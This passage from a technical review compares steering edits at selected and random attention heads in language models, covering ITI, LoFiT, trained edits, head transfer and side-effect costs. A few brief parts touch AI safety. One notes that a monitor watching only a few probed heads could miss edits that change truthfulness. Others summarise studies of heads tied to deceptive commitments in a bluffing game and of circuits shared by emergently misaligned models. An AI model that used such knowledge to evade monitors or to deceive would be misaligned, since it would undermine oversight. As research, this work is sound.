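As before, $p$ comes from the edited model and $p_0$ from the original. DPO always rewards a wider gap between the true answer and the false one, while IPO sets a target gap of $1/(2\tau)$ and penalizes overshooting it. Wang and Veitch tried values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.5, which set targets from 5 down to 1. An edit that doubles the probability of the true answer and halves that of the false one produces a gap of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, which exceeds the lowest target.

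They first trained the edit on all heads, which gave a nearly perfect trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ITI's. This is what they mean by aligning the full model, although it trains only rank-1 changes to the output projections and leaves the MLPs and the other attention weights frozen. The result also casts doubt on Li and colleagues' finding that shifting every head works worse than shifting a few. Their finding seems to be due to a weakness of computed directions, since a trained edit across all heads works very well.

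Wang and Veitch then confined the edit to 16 heads. Editing the heads with the best probes worked about as well as the unrestricted edit. Editing random heads often worked just as well, even though ITI's offsets had mostly failed on the same random sets. They plot these results but report no significance test for this comparison, so selected heads could still have a small advantage.

### When one head is enough

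Training an edit at sixteen heads might allow enough freedom to produce almost any behavior. To rule this out, Wang and Veitch picked 24 single heads at random and trained an edit at each one. At five of these heads, the edit worked as well as the unrestricted edit, and no probe was accurate at any of the five.

The other 19 of the 24 heads fell short, so the choice of head can matter a great deal when only one is available. Five out of 24 is 21%, but with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 40%, or roughly 90 to 410 heads in a model with 1,024.

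It also helps explain why random sets of 16 heads did so well. If 21% of heads are good enough on their own, the chance that a random set of 16 contains none of them is about $0.79^{16}$, or 2%. In nearly every random set, training could therefore concentrate the edit in a head that is good enough. For this kind of edit, selection should matter most with very few heads and hardly at all with the 32 or 48 that LoFiT uses.

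### Explaining the disagreement

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Wang and Veitch base their main conclusion on generated answers. On multiple-choice scores, they found a slight advantage for heads with accurate probes, though a smaller one than with ITI's computed offsets. Yin and colleagues tested random heads on TruthfulQA only with MC1, a multiple-choice score, and heads with accurate probes scored 4.7 points higher than random ones. The two studies agree fairly well on multiple choice. They could still directly contradict each other on generated TruthfulQA answers, but nobody has tested LoFiT's offsets at random heads on those.

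Wang and Veitch suggest that heads with accurate probes might be special for changing what a model "knows", as measured by the probabilities it gives to fixed answers, but not for controlling what it writes. They stress that their results aren't rigorous evidence for this. A simpler possible explanation is that the probes and the multiple-choice scores both use TruthfulQA's reference answers. A head that distinguishes the style of those answers could be a good place to change their relative probabilities, even if the model relies on other heads when it writes.

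The type of test can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model also writes its own answer for MQuAKE, and LoFiT's heads still beat random ones by 4.9 points.

Wang and Veitch's edit also has more capacity than LoFiT's fixed offsets, which train only 128 numbers per head. It trains those 128 plus another 4,096 for the strength in each affected layer, so a single-head edit has 4,224 trained numbers. Sixteen random heads usually fall in about 13 different layers, so editing them involves roughly 55,000 numbers, compared with 2,048 for fixed offsets at the same heads.

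Most of those extra numbers are in $a$, which reads the outputs of every head in the layer, including those outside the chosen set. In an invented example, a layer has two heads that each output one number. Head 1 outputs 1 if a question invites a misconception and −1 if it doesn't. Head 2 always outputs 0, and the rules allow edits only there.

| Edit at head 2 | Question inviting a misconception | Ordinary question |
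|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed offset of 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strength from both heads, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = 2$ | 2 | −2 |

With the last edit, head 2 passes on information that otherwise only head 1 carries. The edit changes only head 2's output, but the change depends on the whole layer. Editing a randomly chosen head can therefore work even if that head carries no useful information of its own.

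Wang and Veitch note that a constant could replace the variable strength, but say they kept the variable one because it comes closer to the best possible edit at a location. That choice is sensible for their question, but it means their experiment doesn't show how well LoFiT's fixed offsets would work at random heads. Repeating the experiment with a constant strength would help settle the disagreement, as would a version in which $a$ depends only on the chosen heads.

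A ceiling effect may contribute too. If almost every set of heads allows a nearly perfect score, no selection method can do much better than random choice. The LoFiT results loosely fit this pattern, since selection helped least on CLUTRR, where random heads already averaged 88%, and most on TruthfulQA, where they averaged 52%.

Finally, some of what a model learns from training on TruthfulQA may be easy to add through any head. For example, a general tendency to deny claims requires little information about the particular question, so many heads could supply it. This would explain why random heads work so well, but it would not imply that they could correct individual factual errors equally well.

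### Selected and random heads in other steering methods

Other recent experiments mostly fit the pattern that selecting heads helps computed edits. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* is the clearest example. Its method, V-Steer, handles conflicts between a system prompt and a user's message. For example, the system prompt might tell the model to answer in English while the user asks for French. The model should follow the system prompt, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in only about 8% of such tests.

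V-Steer selects heads through which the user's instruction contributes more to the first output token than the system's instruction does. At those heads, it multiplies the value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25. It repeats this selection for every prompt and uses multipliers set by hand, so it requires no training.

The table shows average accuracy over four versions of the test. An output counts as collapsed if any run of five consecutive words or tokens appears in it more than twice.

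| Heads edited in Llama-3.1-8B | Followed the system prompt (%) | Collapsed outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | – |
| Selected by V-Steer | 82.0 | 0.02 |
| All | 83.0 | 0.29 |
| A random half | 61.6 | 0.35 |
| Only those V-Steer left out | 9.8 | 0.38 |

The random half did 20 points worse than the selected heads and collapsed about 17 times as often. Collapse was still rare, at about one output in 290, compared with one in 5,000 (0.02%) for the selected heads. The ratio may therefore be based on only a handful of cases.

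The random test edited half of all heads, which may differ from the number that V-Steer selects, so it isn't a standard random-head control. It probably worked as well as it did because a random half should include about half of the selected heads. Editing only the heads that V-Steer left out barely helped, but editing every head made the model follow the system prompt as often as editing only the selected ones. For this task, the main benefit of editing selected heads instead of all of them is fewer collapsed outputs.

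The evidence from reducing harmful output is harder to interpret because random heads sometimes help too. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) compares random heads with those chosen by Soteria, a method that looks for heads responsible for harmful content. Soteria reduced harmful output much more in every setting. The thesis calls the effect of random heads marginal, which is true for Qwen, where the harmful share on one benchmark fell by 0.01 to 0.03. For Llama, however, random heads lowered it from 0.42 to 0.32 in widely used languages and from 0.44 to 0.29 in moderately used ones, reductions of about a quarter and a third. Comparing Soteria only with the unedited model would therefore overstate the benefit of its choice of heads.

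Heads that steer a model more strongly aren't always the better choice. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) steers queries, which changes where heads attend. On TruthfulQA, heads with a high "risk" of harmful changes in attention steered the model more strongly than the heads that best separated the two classes of answer. But they did more damage to the model's general usefulness, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

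### How much do random sets differ?

Random heads are an unreliable baseline if results vary widely from one random set to another. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) measured this variation in models that answer questions about audio. Each recording contained six speakers in turn, and the edit forced selected heads to attend to one of them so that the model would describe that speaker. Guessing would succeed on 17% of trials.

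Selecting the heads almost certainly helped. With 100 selected heads, the edit succeeded on 98% of trials in Qwen2-Audio and 91% in SALMONN. With 100 random heads from the same range of layers, it succeeded on 6% and 17%.

Smaller sets were much less predictable. In a third model, Ultravox, Das drew five random sets of 29 heads with the same number in each layer as a selected set. Their success rates ranged from 0.8% to 65%. The selected set scored 38%, so a comparison with just one random set could have shown either a large benefit or a large loss from selection. In Qwen2-Audio, five sets of 34 heads ranged only from 13% to 16%, so the variation in one model is a poor guide to the variation in another.

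Das points out that the usual error bars don't account for this problem. They come from resampling the test questions, so they show how a score might change with different questions, but the random draw of heads adds more uncertainty. If random sets of offsets vary even a tenth as much as they did in Ultravox, chance variation in the single set drawn per model could explain much of LoFiT's 4-point advantage.

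Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, drew many more random sets of heads, this time in a model that reads images. They took the top 100 heads from each of 12 versions of a score that ranks heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image. Each test image was a grid of four photographs. They made the chosen heads attend almost exclusively to the photograph with the right answer, then to a wrong one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer differed between the two cases.

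None of the 12 selected sets steered significantly better than random sets from the same layers. One selected set produced a difference of 0.148, while its random counterparts averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84.

For a given selected set, Kadir and Sonntag count how many of $R$ random sets score at least as high. If that number is $k$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{R+1}$$

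With one random set, the smallest possible value is 0.5, however wide the gap. At least 19 sets are needed to reach 0.05.

Both of these studies change attention weights instead of adding vectors to head outputs, so their numbers don't apply to ITI or LoFiT. Kadir and Sonntag also used an extremely strong edit. A small trial suggested that several selected sets of heads might beat random ones when the edit is weaker, so their negative result may apply only at full strength.

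### Does a successful edit show where a behavior is located?

Whether choosing heads makes an edit work better is a practical question. Interpretability researchers often go further and treat a successful edit as evidence that a behavior is located at the edited heads. For example, if shifting 16 heads makes a model more truthful, they may infer that those heads encode truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch mainly challenge this second claim. In their experiment, editing the selected heads worked about as well as possible, but so did editing randomly chosen heads. A successful edit therefore can't show by itself that the model represents truth in those heads.

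Fine-tuning an otherwise irrelevant head can change a model's behavior because later layers respond to a vector in the residual stream regardless of which head wrote it. Training can make the head write a signal that the model would normally get from somewhere else. A successful edit therefore shows that later layers respond to the signal, but it doesn't show what the head did before training.

A similar dispute arose over editing facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) examined causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a fact. According to Wang and Veitch's summary, causal tracing didn't indicate which MLP layer was best to edit to override that fact. Wang and Veitch make the converse point, that successful editing doesn't identify a location.

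LoFiT's selected heads outperform random ones by a few points of accuracy, which makes selection worthwhile if it takes little compute. But this advantage doesn't show that the selected heads play any part in the original behavior. Some may simply be better places to insert a vector, for example because later layers are especially sensitive to the directions they write in.

Wang and Veitch also suggest that truthfulness doesn't appear to be localizable at all, but their experiment can't show this. A model could normally rely on a few particular heads for truthful answers and still respond to a strong signal from many others. Testing this would require switching off the selected heads and checking whether the unedited model becomes less truthful. Neither Wang and Veitch nor Yin and colleagues ran that test.

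Kadir and Sonntag show why it could give a different answer. Besides steering their selected heads, they blocked them from attending to the image. In one set, steering had worked no better than it did with random heads, but blocking lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.13, while blocking random heads had almost no effect. Two of the 12 selected sets beat all 250 of their random counterparts. The model evidently relied on those heads, even though steering them had not shown this. The reverse can also happen, because backup heads may compensate when a head the model normally uses is blocked.

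According to Wang and Veitch, monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require those heads to be the only place that controls truthfulness, or at least a necessary one. Their trained edits changed how truthful the answers were by altering unrelated heads, so someone watching only the heads with the best probes could miss such a change.

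## Do the same heads serve other tasks and other models?

Offsets usually work best at heads selected for the same task, although a few heads matter for many tasks. Heads also seem to keep most of their roles when developers fine-tune a base model into a chat model. However, a head's number in one model does not identify the head with the same role in a separately trained model.

### Training offsets at another task's heads

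To test whether the heads LoFiT selects are specific to a task, Yin and colleagues selected heads on one task and trained offsets at those heads for another. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, heads selected on the same task consistently outperformed heads selected on a different one in all three models. Using heads from a different task lowered TruthfulQA scores by up to 10 points, and with Llama 2-13B those heads could do worse than random ones. On CLUTRR, the choice of heads made little difference.

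Yin and colleagues suggest that the selected heads might have very specific functions. Heads borrowed from another task could also fail because they are in the wrong layers. In the two Llama 2 models, the heads LoFiT selects cluster in different places for different tasks. A random set covers much of the model, so some of its heads will probably be in suitable layers, while a borrowed cluster can miss those layers completely.

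The results for whole layers fit this explanation. On TruthfulQA with Llama 2-13B, training all the offsets in the best-probed layer did far worse than training them at random heads, so concentrating the edit in a poor place can greatly reduce performance. On MQuAKE, the best-probed layer averaged 72.7% across the three models, almost the same as LoFiT's 73.0% and well above the 68.1% for random heads. For that task, finding a good layer seems to matter about as much as finding good heads. Training offsets at random heads from the borrowed cluster's layers would distinguish between the two explanations.

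The loss function may also contribute. Only TruthfulQA used DPO, so swapping heads between it and another task also changes the loss used for selection. This can't explain every drop in accuracy, because MQuAKE also lost accuracy with heads selected on CLUTRR, and those two tasks use the same loss.

For CLUTRR, Yin and colleagues' explanation is that models adapt to this relatively easy task without needing particular heads. Their other results mostly support this. Random heads achieve 98% of LoFiT's gain on CLUTRR, compared with 90% on MQuAKE and 78% on TruthfulQA. The unedited models also score much higher on CLUTRR, averaging 63%.

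A ceiling on the scores is only part of the reason, though. LoFiT averages 88.7% on CLUTRR when it edits 3% of the heads and 91.8% when it edits 10%, so better heads could still have raised the score somewhat. Location also matters somewhat, since offsets in the best-probed layer averaged 85.2%, three points below random heads. Good results on CLUTRR therefore seem to require edits in several layers, but almost any heads there will work.

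### How much do the selected sets overlap?

Yin and colleagues also measured how many heads the sets for two tasks have in common. They call their measure Jaccard similarity, but their formula divides the number of shared heads by $K$, the size of one set. This gives the shared fraction, $s$. Jaccard similarity normally divides by the number of heads that appear in at least one of the sets:

$$J = \frac{sK}{2K - sK} = \frac{s}{2-s}$$

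In every model, LoFiT's sets for different tasks share less than a third of their heads. A shared fraction of one third is a true Jaccard similarity of 0.2, so comparing the paper's values directly with Jaccard scores from other work would make the sets look more alike than they are.

Two random sets of $K$ heads from a model with $N$ heads share a fraction $K/N$ of their heads on average. For Llama 2-7B this is 32/1,024, or about 3%, which is one head out of 32. Two sets that share a third of their heads, about 11, are mostly different but still overlap far more than chance predicts. Fewer than 1 in 200 pairs of random sets would share five or more heads. Yin and colleagues report that the overlaps between tasks were greater than random.

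Repeating the selection on the same task with a different random seed gave approximately the same heads, so the low overlap between tasks is not just training noise. Selecting heads with different training examples would be a stricter test of stability.

Counting shared heads misses cases in which two tasks use neighboring heads that do similar work. Yin and colleagues also compared how each task's heads are distributed across layers, using the earth mover's distance. This is the average number of layers that heads would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In some cases, a task's set was farther from another task's set than from a random set.

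One task's heads can be farther from another task's heads than from a set spread evenly over the model, if each task's heads are concentrated in different layers. Suppose one task's heads are all in layer 8 of a 32-layer model and another's are all in layer 24. They are 16 layers apart, while the average distance from layer 8 to an evenly spread set is only about 10. This could also explain why heads chosen for another task sometimes do worse than random ones.

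### Heads that matter for many tasks

Oikarinen and colleagues found two heads in Llama-3.2-1B that training strengthened on all four datasets, which is the best evidence that editing the same heads can help across tasks. Switching these two heads off lowered average accuracy by about four points, and doubling them raised it by one. Most of the other heads that training changed received a large weight on only one dataset.

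Oikarinen and colleagues believe that the two heads support in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After they trained the head weights to recognize phishing addresses, the model also got slightly better at the other three datasets, which is further evidence for this view.

However, all four tasks have the same format. The prompt lists the possible labels, gives ten labelled examples and asks for one more label. Heads that help the model find and repeat labels would be useful on all four, but they might help little on a task like TruthfulQA. Oikarinen and colleagues also don't report what happens when they double two random heads, so the one-point gain is weaker evidence than the four-point loss.

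*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes task-recognition heads, which help a model recognize the kind of task, from task-learning heads, which help it learn how inputs map to answers. The task-recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, while the task-learning heads varied substantially. In three Llama models, switching off the top 3% of task-recognition heads identified on a movie-review sentiment dataset cut accuracy to nearly zero on three other datasets and had a smaller effect on two more.

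A general head can also do one abstract job with different content. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that all six of its tasks share. One puts much of its attention on whichever tokens hold the problem's key information, with 34% on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in a task about people. Another is an attention sink, which puts most of its attention on a token with little useful content, so its presence in every task is not a good reason to edit it.

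The amount of overlap depends heavily on how heads are scored. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) ranks heads in four video models by their importance for recognizing actions. Removing the top quarter also substantially lowered accuracy on other tasks, and in every model the top quarters for actions and for objects shared more heads than expected by chance. By contrast, *CASS* (2026) reports low overlap between many pairs of language tasks and moderate overlap between coding and mathematics. But it scores a head by how far its contribution to one task exceeds its average across tasks, so a head that contributes equally to every task gets a low score.

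A model can have both general-purpose and specialized heads. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) compares models fine-tuned for code, mathematics and instruction following. In layers 17 to 31, the weights that mattered for the three models fell into two groups, one with high overlap between models and the other with almost none. The paper interprets the first group as general-purpose heads and the second as specialized ones.

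### Reusing heads within one ability

Heads seem easier to reuse between tasks that require the same ability. The top math heads that Bair and colleagues switched off in Llama-3.1-8B mattered for both GSM8K and a separate arithmetic test. *The Point of No Return* (2026) reports a similar result for deception. The researchers used a bluffing game to choose a small set of heads. Replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from honest reasoning lowered the probability of sentences in which the model commits to deceiving, both in the game and in several other settings. The effect varied in size but was larger than in the control experiments for every model.

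*Probing and Boosting Large Language Models Capabilities via Attention Heads* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to choose training data. It finds the heads that best predict each of five abilities, including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, and describes complex tasks as combinations of those abilities. On two broad benchmarks, the data chosen this way gave accuracy 1 to 1.5 points higher than a gradient-based method did.

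A single set of heads can also work across very different subjects. In *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) classify photographs using the outputs of attention heads in models that process images and text. They record each head's output for the image and for a short description of every possible class, compare the two, and average the predictions of 20 heads to choose the class.

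They chose these 20 heads once per model, using ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and used the same heads on 12 other datasets, which included aircraft, textures and satellite images. For Qwen2-VL, average accuracy rose from 76.1% when the model picked an answer itself to 86.2% with the fixed heads. The same comparison using the model's final output vector gave 81.1%, so about half of the gain came from using the heads. On LLaVA-OV, another model of this type, the fixed heads scored 82.1%, compared with 79.7% for the model's own answers.

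These results show that a fixed set of heads can transfer between subjects, but every task was image classification. When de Senneville and colleagues classify by similarity to labelled images instead of class names, they still choose a separate set of heads for each dataset. They also only read the heads, so the results don't show whether the same 20 would be good ones to edit.

### When removing a head improves a task

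A head that helps with one task may interfere with another. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for heads whose removal improves a model's performance on a task without any training. They switched off each head separately, kept the ten whose removal gave the best results, and tested every combination of up to three of those. They then tested the best combination on new examples.

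The table shows accuracy in percent before and after removal. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and MBPP tests whether it can write short Python programs.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
| BoolQ | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| HellaSwag | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |
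| MBPP | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

All 12 results improved, which would be very unlikely if removal had no real benefit. But some of the gains are small, such as the 1.6 points on MBPP for SmolLM3, which amount to eight programs out of 500. Nguyen and colleagues also say they haven't established whether different selection examples would lead to the same heads.

To explain how training could produce such heads, they analyze a tiny attention model with three heads and two tasks. Each input contains three numbers, and $U$, $V$ and $W$ are each randomly 1 or −1:

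- Task A has the input $(U, V, 0)$ and the correct answer $bV$, so $U$ is a distraction.
- Task B has the input $(U, 0, W)$ and the correct answer $aU + cW$, so $U$ is useful.

The model's prediction turns out to be a weighted sum of the three inputs, $w_0x_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and each head can supply part of each weight. The average squared errors are

$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1-b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0-a)^2 + (w_2-c)^2$$

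The tasks agree about $w_1$ and $w_2$ but not about $w_0$, the weight on $U$. Task A needs it to be 0, and task B needs it to be $a$. Training on both equally leads to the compromise $a/2$. With $a = 2$ and the other two weights correct, the errors are:

| | Weight on $U$ | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Best for B | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After joint training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
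| After removing the head that supplies the weight on $U$ | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Removing the head therefore eliminates the model's error on A but quadruples its error on B. The total error doubles, which would explain why training kept the head.

This only works if one head supplies all the weight on $U$ and little else. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent concentrates each input's weight in a single head when training starts from very small random values. Intuitively, a head's contribution grows faster the larger it already is, so a head with a favorable start can fit the data before the others have grown much. Which head ends up with each input's weight is random. The head that supplies the weight on $U$ does so for neither of the other two inputs with probability $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{9}$. Otherwise, removing it also destroys something useful.

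The proof shows that even perfect joint training can leave a head that harms one of the tasks, but as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that this happens in language models. The third input is always 0 in task A, so the inputs reveal the task, but a simple weighted sum can't use this information to ignore $U$. A language model can adapt much more to its prompt. The results for the real models cover only the task for which the researchers chose the heads, so they don't show whether removing those heads harmed the other tasks.

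### Comparing heads between architectures

A list such as "layer 14, head 18" can't transfer between models with different grids of heads. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 24 heads, while Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers of 16. SmolLM3-3B has the same grid as Qwen2.5-3B, but a list for one would still be useless for the other because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the sum over heads, so the model's output stays the same. In the toy model, too, a different random start can put the same function in another head.

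Yin and colleagues swapped heads between tasks within each model, not between models. They write in their introduction that LoFiT finds different subsets of heads in Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B and that these are not interchangeable, which could be misread as a result about moving heads from one model to another.

Researchers can instead compare what heads do, such as which tokens they attend to, which words they make more likely, or which abilities get worse without them. They can also compare relative depth, such as whether the useful heads are about halfway through the model. But depth is an unreliable guide for LoFiT, which selected heads in different parts of Gemma and the Llama 2 models for the same task. Anyone using LoFiT on a new architecture should run the selection again.

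### From a base model to its fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuned versions of a model are a special case because their training starts from the base model's weights. Head 18 in layer 14, for example, begins as the same head in every version. The question is how far fine-tuning changes its role.

Several comparisons suggest that the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model usually share many of the same heads. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) examines heads that settle conflicts between a prompt and what a model learned in training. In three model families, the heads used by the two versions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.82, but the versions weighted them differently. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also reports large overlaps for what it calls lexical task heads in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, though the base versions had fewer of these heads for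 most tasks.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate toward it. It compares the most important 5% of connections between components. Base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared 64–66% of these connections, and low and high anchors within a single model shared 66–71%. Instruction tuning therefore changed which connections were in the top 5% only slightly more than switching from a low anchor to a high one did.

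*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) identifies the heads that LLaMA-7B uses to keep track of objects, then tests the same heads in Vicuna and two other fine-tuned versions of the model. It concludes that fine-tuning strengthens a mechanism the base model already has.

Fine-tuning on different data can affect the same heads. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three versions of one model that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data. It ranks 368 heads by how far copying each one into the base model moves that model toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions, and each pair of versions shared seven of their top ten. Two random sets of ten heads would share fewer than one on average.

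*Rewired or Gated?* argues that interpretability and control tools developed on base models should therefore transfer directly to their instruction-tuned versions. This is plausible for lists of heads but less certain for finished edits, because the same offset or scale may have a different effect if instruction tuning has strengthened a head's contribution. None of these comparisons involves training offsets in a chat model at heads selected in its base version, which would be the most direct test for LoFiT.

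### From one language to another

There is much less evidence about languages. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Held and Yang found in 2023 that some heads in multilingual models interfere with particular languages, and that removing them can improve performance in a chosen language. *Focusing on Language* assumes, in its soft weighting over heads, that languages rely on the same heads to different degrees.

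Neither result shows whether heads selected for a task in English would suit the same task in another language, such as Turkish. A head that processes meaning might work in both languages, but one that mainly makes English words more likely probably wouldn't. Yin and colleagues tested LoFiT only in English and list this as a limitation.

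## How many heads, how strong an edit, and at what cost?

ITI has two settings to choose by hand: $K$, the number of heads to edit, and $\alpha$, the intervention strength. LoFiT has only $K$, because training sets the length of each offset. Raising either setting changes the model more, and some of that change affects abilities nobody meant to alter.

### How the two settings combine

Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the length of every shift, while doubling $K$ adds new shifts, whose combined effect depends on how closely their directions align. Suppose $K$ heads in one layer each add a vector of length $\alpha c$ to the residual stream, where $c$ is the length at strength 1. The sum has length $\alpha c K$ if the vectors all point the same way and $\alpha c\sqrt{K}$ if they are perpendicular to one another. In the perpendicular case, 48 heads at strength 15 and 12 heads at strength 30 both produce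 a sum of length about $104c$, but the 12-head edit pushes each of its heads twice as far from its usual output.

A fair comparison of different numbers of heads needs a separately chosen edit strength, $\alpha$, for each number. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* reports a test in which $\alpha$ was chosen this way, using validation problems. Heads whose activations best separated good from bad reasoning still had no consistent advantage over random ones.

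Li and colleagues varied the number of heads edited, $K$, and the strength of the edit, $\alpha$, on LLaMA-7B. They used 5% of TruthfulQA's questions to find heads and directions and another 5% for validation. As the edit got stronger, True × Info rose and then fell. They chose $K = 48$, just under 5% of the heads, and $\alpha = 15$. They say they have no theoretical argument for the best values.

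Refusals alone could produce this rise and fall. In the earlier example, a model that starts at 30% reaches 42% by refusing half of the questions it would have got wrong. If it refuses all of them, its score drops back to 30%. ITI also corrects some answers, but Li and colleagues found more "I have no comment" replies at higher strengths. They suggest choosing $\alpha$ by trial and error, with a higher value for users who are especially worried about false answers.

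Settings that work well for one model or method may work poorly for another. On LLaMA-7B with half of the questions, ITI did best at a strength of 20. In *REAL* (2025), which also edits 48 heads, ITI scored only 26.1 at that strength, while the paper's own adaptive-strength method scored 42.8. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) recommends editing far more heads. Its method ranks heads by probe accuracy, as ITI does, but in both reasoning models tested, it worked best on competition mathematics when it edited about 38% of them.

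### Why trained offsets tolerate more heads

Yin and colleagues varied $K$, the number of heads LoFiT edits, on MQuAKE and CLUTRR. Accuracy rose until they edited about 10–20% of the heads, then leveled off. They attribute the lower accuracy below 10% to the offsets having too few parameters (under 10,000) to express the change the task needs. Editing more heads usually also means editing more layers, so the number of parameters may not be the only reason.

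This test didn't include TruthfulQA, but the main experiments allow a comparison. The table averages their results for Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B.

| Task | About 3% of heads | About 10% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| MQuAKE | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| CLUTRR | 88.7 | 91.8 |

Tripling the number of heads helped on CLUTRR, helped a little on MQuAKE (almost entirely because of Gemma), and made no difference on TruthfulQA, so 3% of the heads seems to be enough for truthfulness.

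Computed shifts respond differently because each is set independently of the others. Suppose a model answers best when the total shift along some direction is 6, and each head's computed shift contributes 1.5. Four heads give 6, but eight give 12, which is as far from the target as no edit. Gradient descent would learn an offset of 1.5 per head with four heads or 0.75 with eight, for a total of 6 in both cases. It can also leave a head's offset near zero if that head doesn't help.

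This protection is limited with the DPO loss that LoFiT uses for TruthfulQA, because that loss has no target like the 6 in this example. Its gradient only gets weaker as the gap between true and false answers grows.

LoFiT's learning rate acts somewhat like $\alpha$. Yin and colleagues found that training with fewer heads needs a higher learning rate. For Llama 2-7B, they used 0.01 with 32 heads and 0.005 with 96 on all three tasks. Each offset probably has to grow longer when fewer of them contribute to the change.

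### Measuring changes to ordinary text

Li and colleagues measured ITI's side effects on ordinary web text with two quantities. Cross-entropy (CE) shows how well the model predicts the text, and KL divergence shows how far the edit has moved its predictions:

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}), \qquad \text{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p(w\mid x_{<t})\,\log\frac{p(w\mid x_{<t})}{p_0(w\mid x_{<t})}$$

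Here $x_t$ is the token that actually comes next, $w$ runs over every possible token, and $p$ and $p_0$ are the edited and unedited models' probabilities. CE can fall if an edit improves predictions, but KL is zero only if the predictions don't change. Perplexity is $e^{\text{CE}}$, so adding 0.1 to CE raises perplexity by about 10%.

| Model | CE before and after ITI | Rise in perplexity | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
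| LLaMA-7B (5% of questions) | 2.16 → 2.48 | 38% | 0.40 |
| Alpaca (two-fold) | 2.56 → 2.92 | 43% | 0.61 |
| Vicuna (two-fold) | 2.63 → 3.36 | 108% | 1.41 |

For scale, turning an even choice between two tokens into a 90–10 choice gives a KL of 0.37. A KL of 1.41 would result if the edit made the model certain of a token it had originally given a probability of 24%. Li and colleagues describe the increases as relatively low, but ITI more than doubled Vicuna's perplexity.

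Supervised fine-tuning made LLaMA-7B's answers almost as truthful as ITI did, with a KL of only 0.01 and a slightly lower CE of 2.10. This comparison favors fine-tuning, because Li and colleagues alternated it with training on the same kind of web text. They report that KL and CE both rose drastically without this extra training. Still, the result shows that leaving the weights unchanged doesn't guarantee a smaller change in behavior.

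The value of $\alpha$ is a poor guide to how much an edit disturbs a model. On LLaMA-7B, ITI's KL was 0.40 with 5% of the questions and a chosen strength of 15, but only 0.27 with half of the questions and a strength of 20. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) supplements nominal strength by plotting the loss of accuracy against how strongly the intended concept shows up in the output, so that two methods can be compared at the same level of success.

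### Why the last increase in strength costs the most

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports KL divergence at several strengths for a vector added at one layer of a small model. KL was 0.019 at strength 10, 0.076 at 20 and 0.303 at 40, so each doubling of the strength roughly quadrupled it.

Calculus predicts this pattern for small edits. KL is at its minimum of zero when there is no edit, so it initially grows in proportion to $\alpha^2$. The probability of a particular answer usually starts to change in proportion to $\alpha$. A weak edit can therefore shift the answer's probability while adding little KL, but each further increase of the same size adds more KL than the last. The quadratic rule can't hold for very large edits. In a model that normalizes its stream, a huge vector would outweigh the rest of the stream, and the predictions would hardly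 depend on the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the next-token probabilities that a transformer approaches in this limit.

The same paper on context grounding mentions a KL limit of 0.1, which Arditi and colleagues used in 2024. ITI's values in the table are 4 to 14 times that limit, but the comparison is rough because the measurements use different text and token positions.

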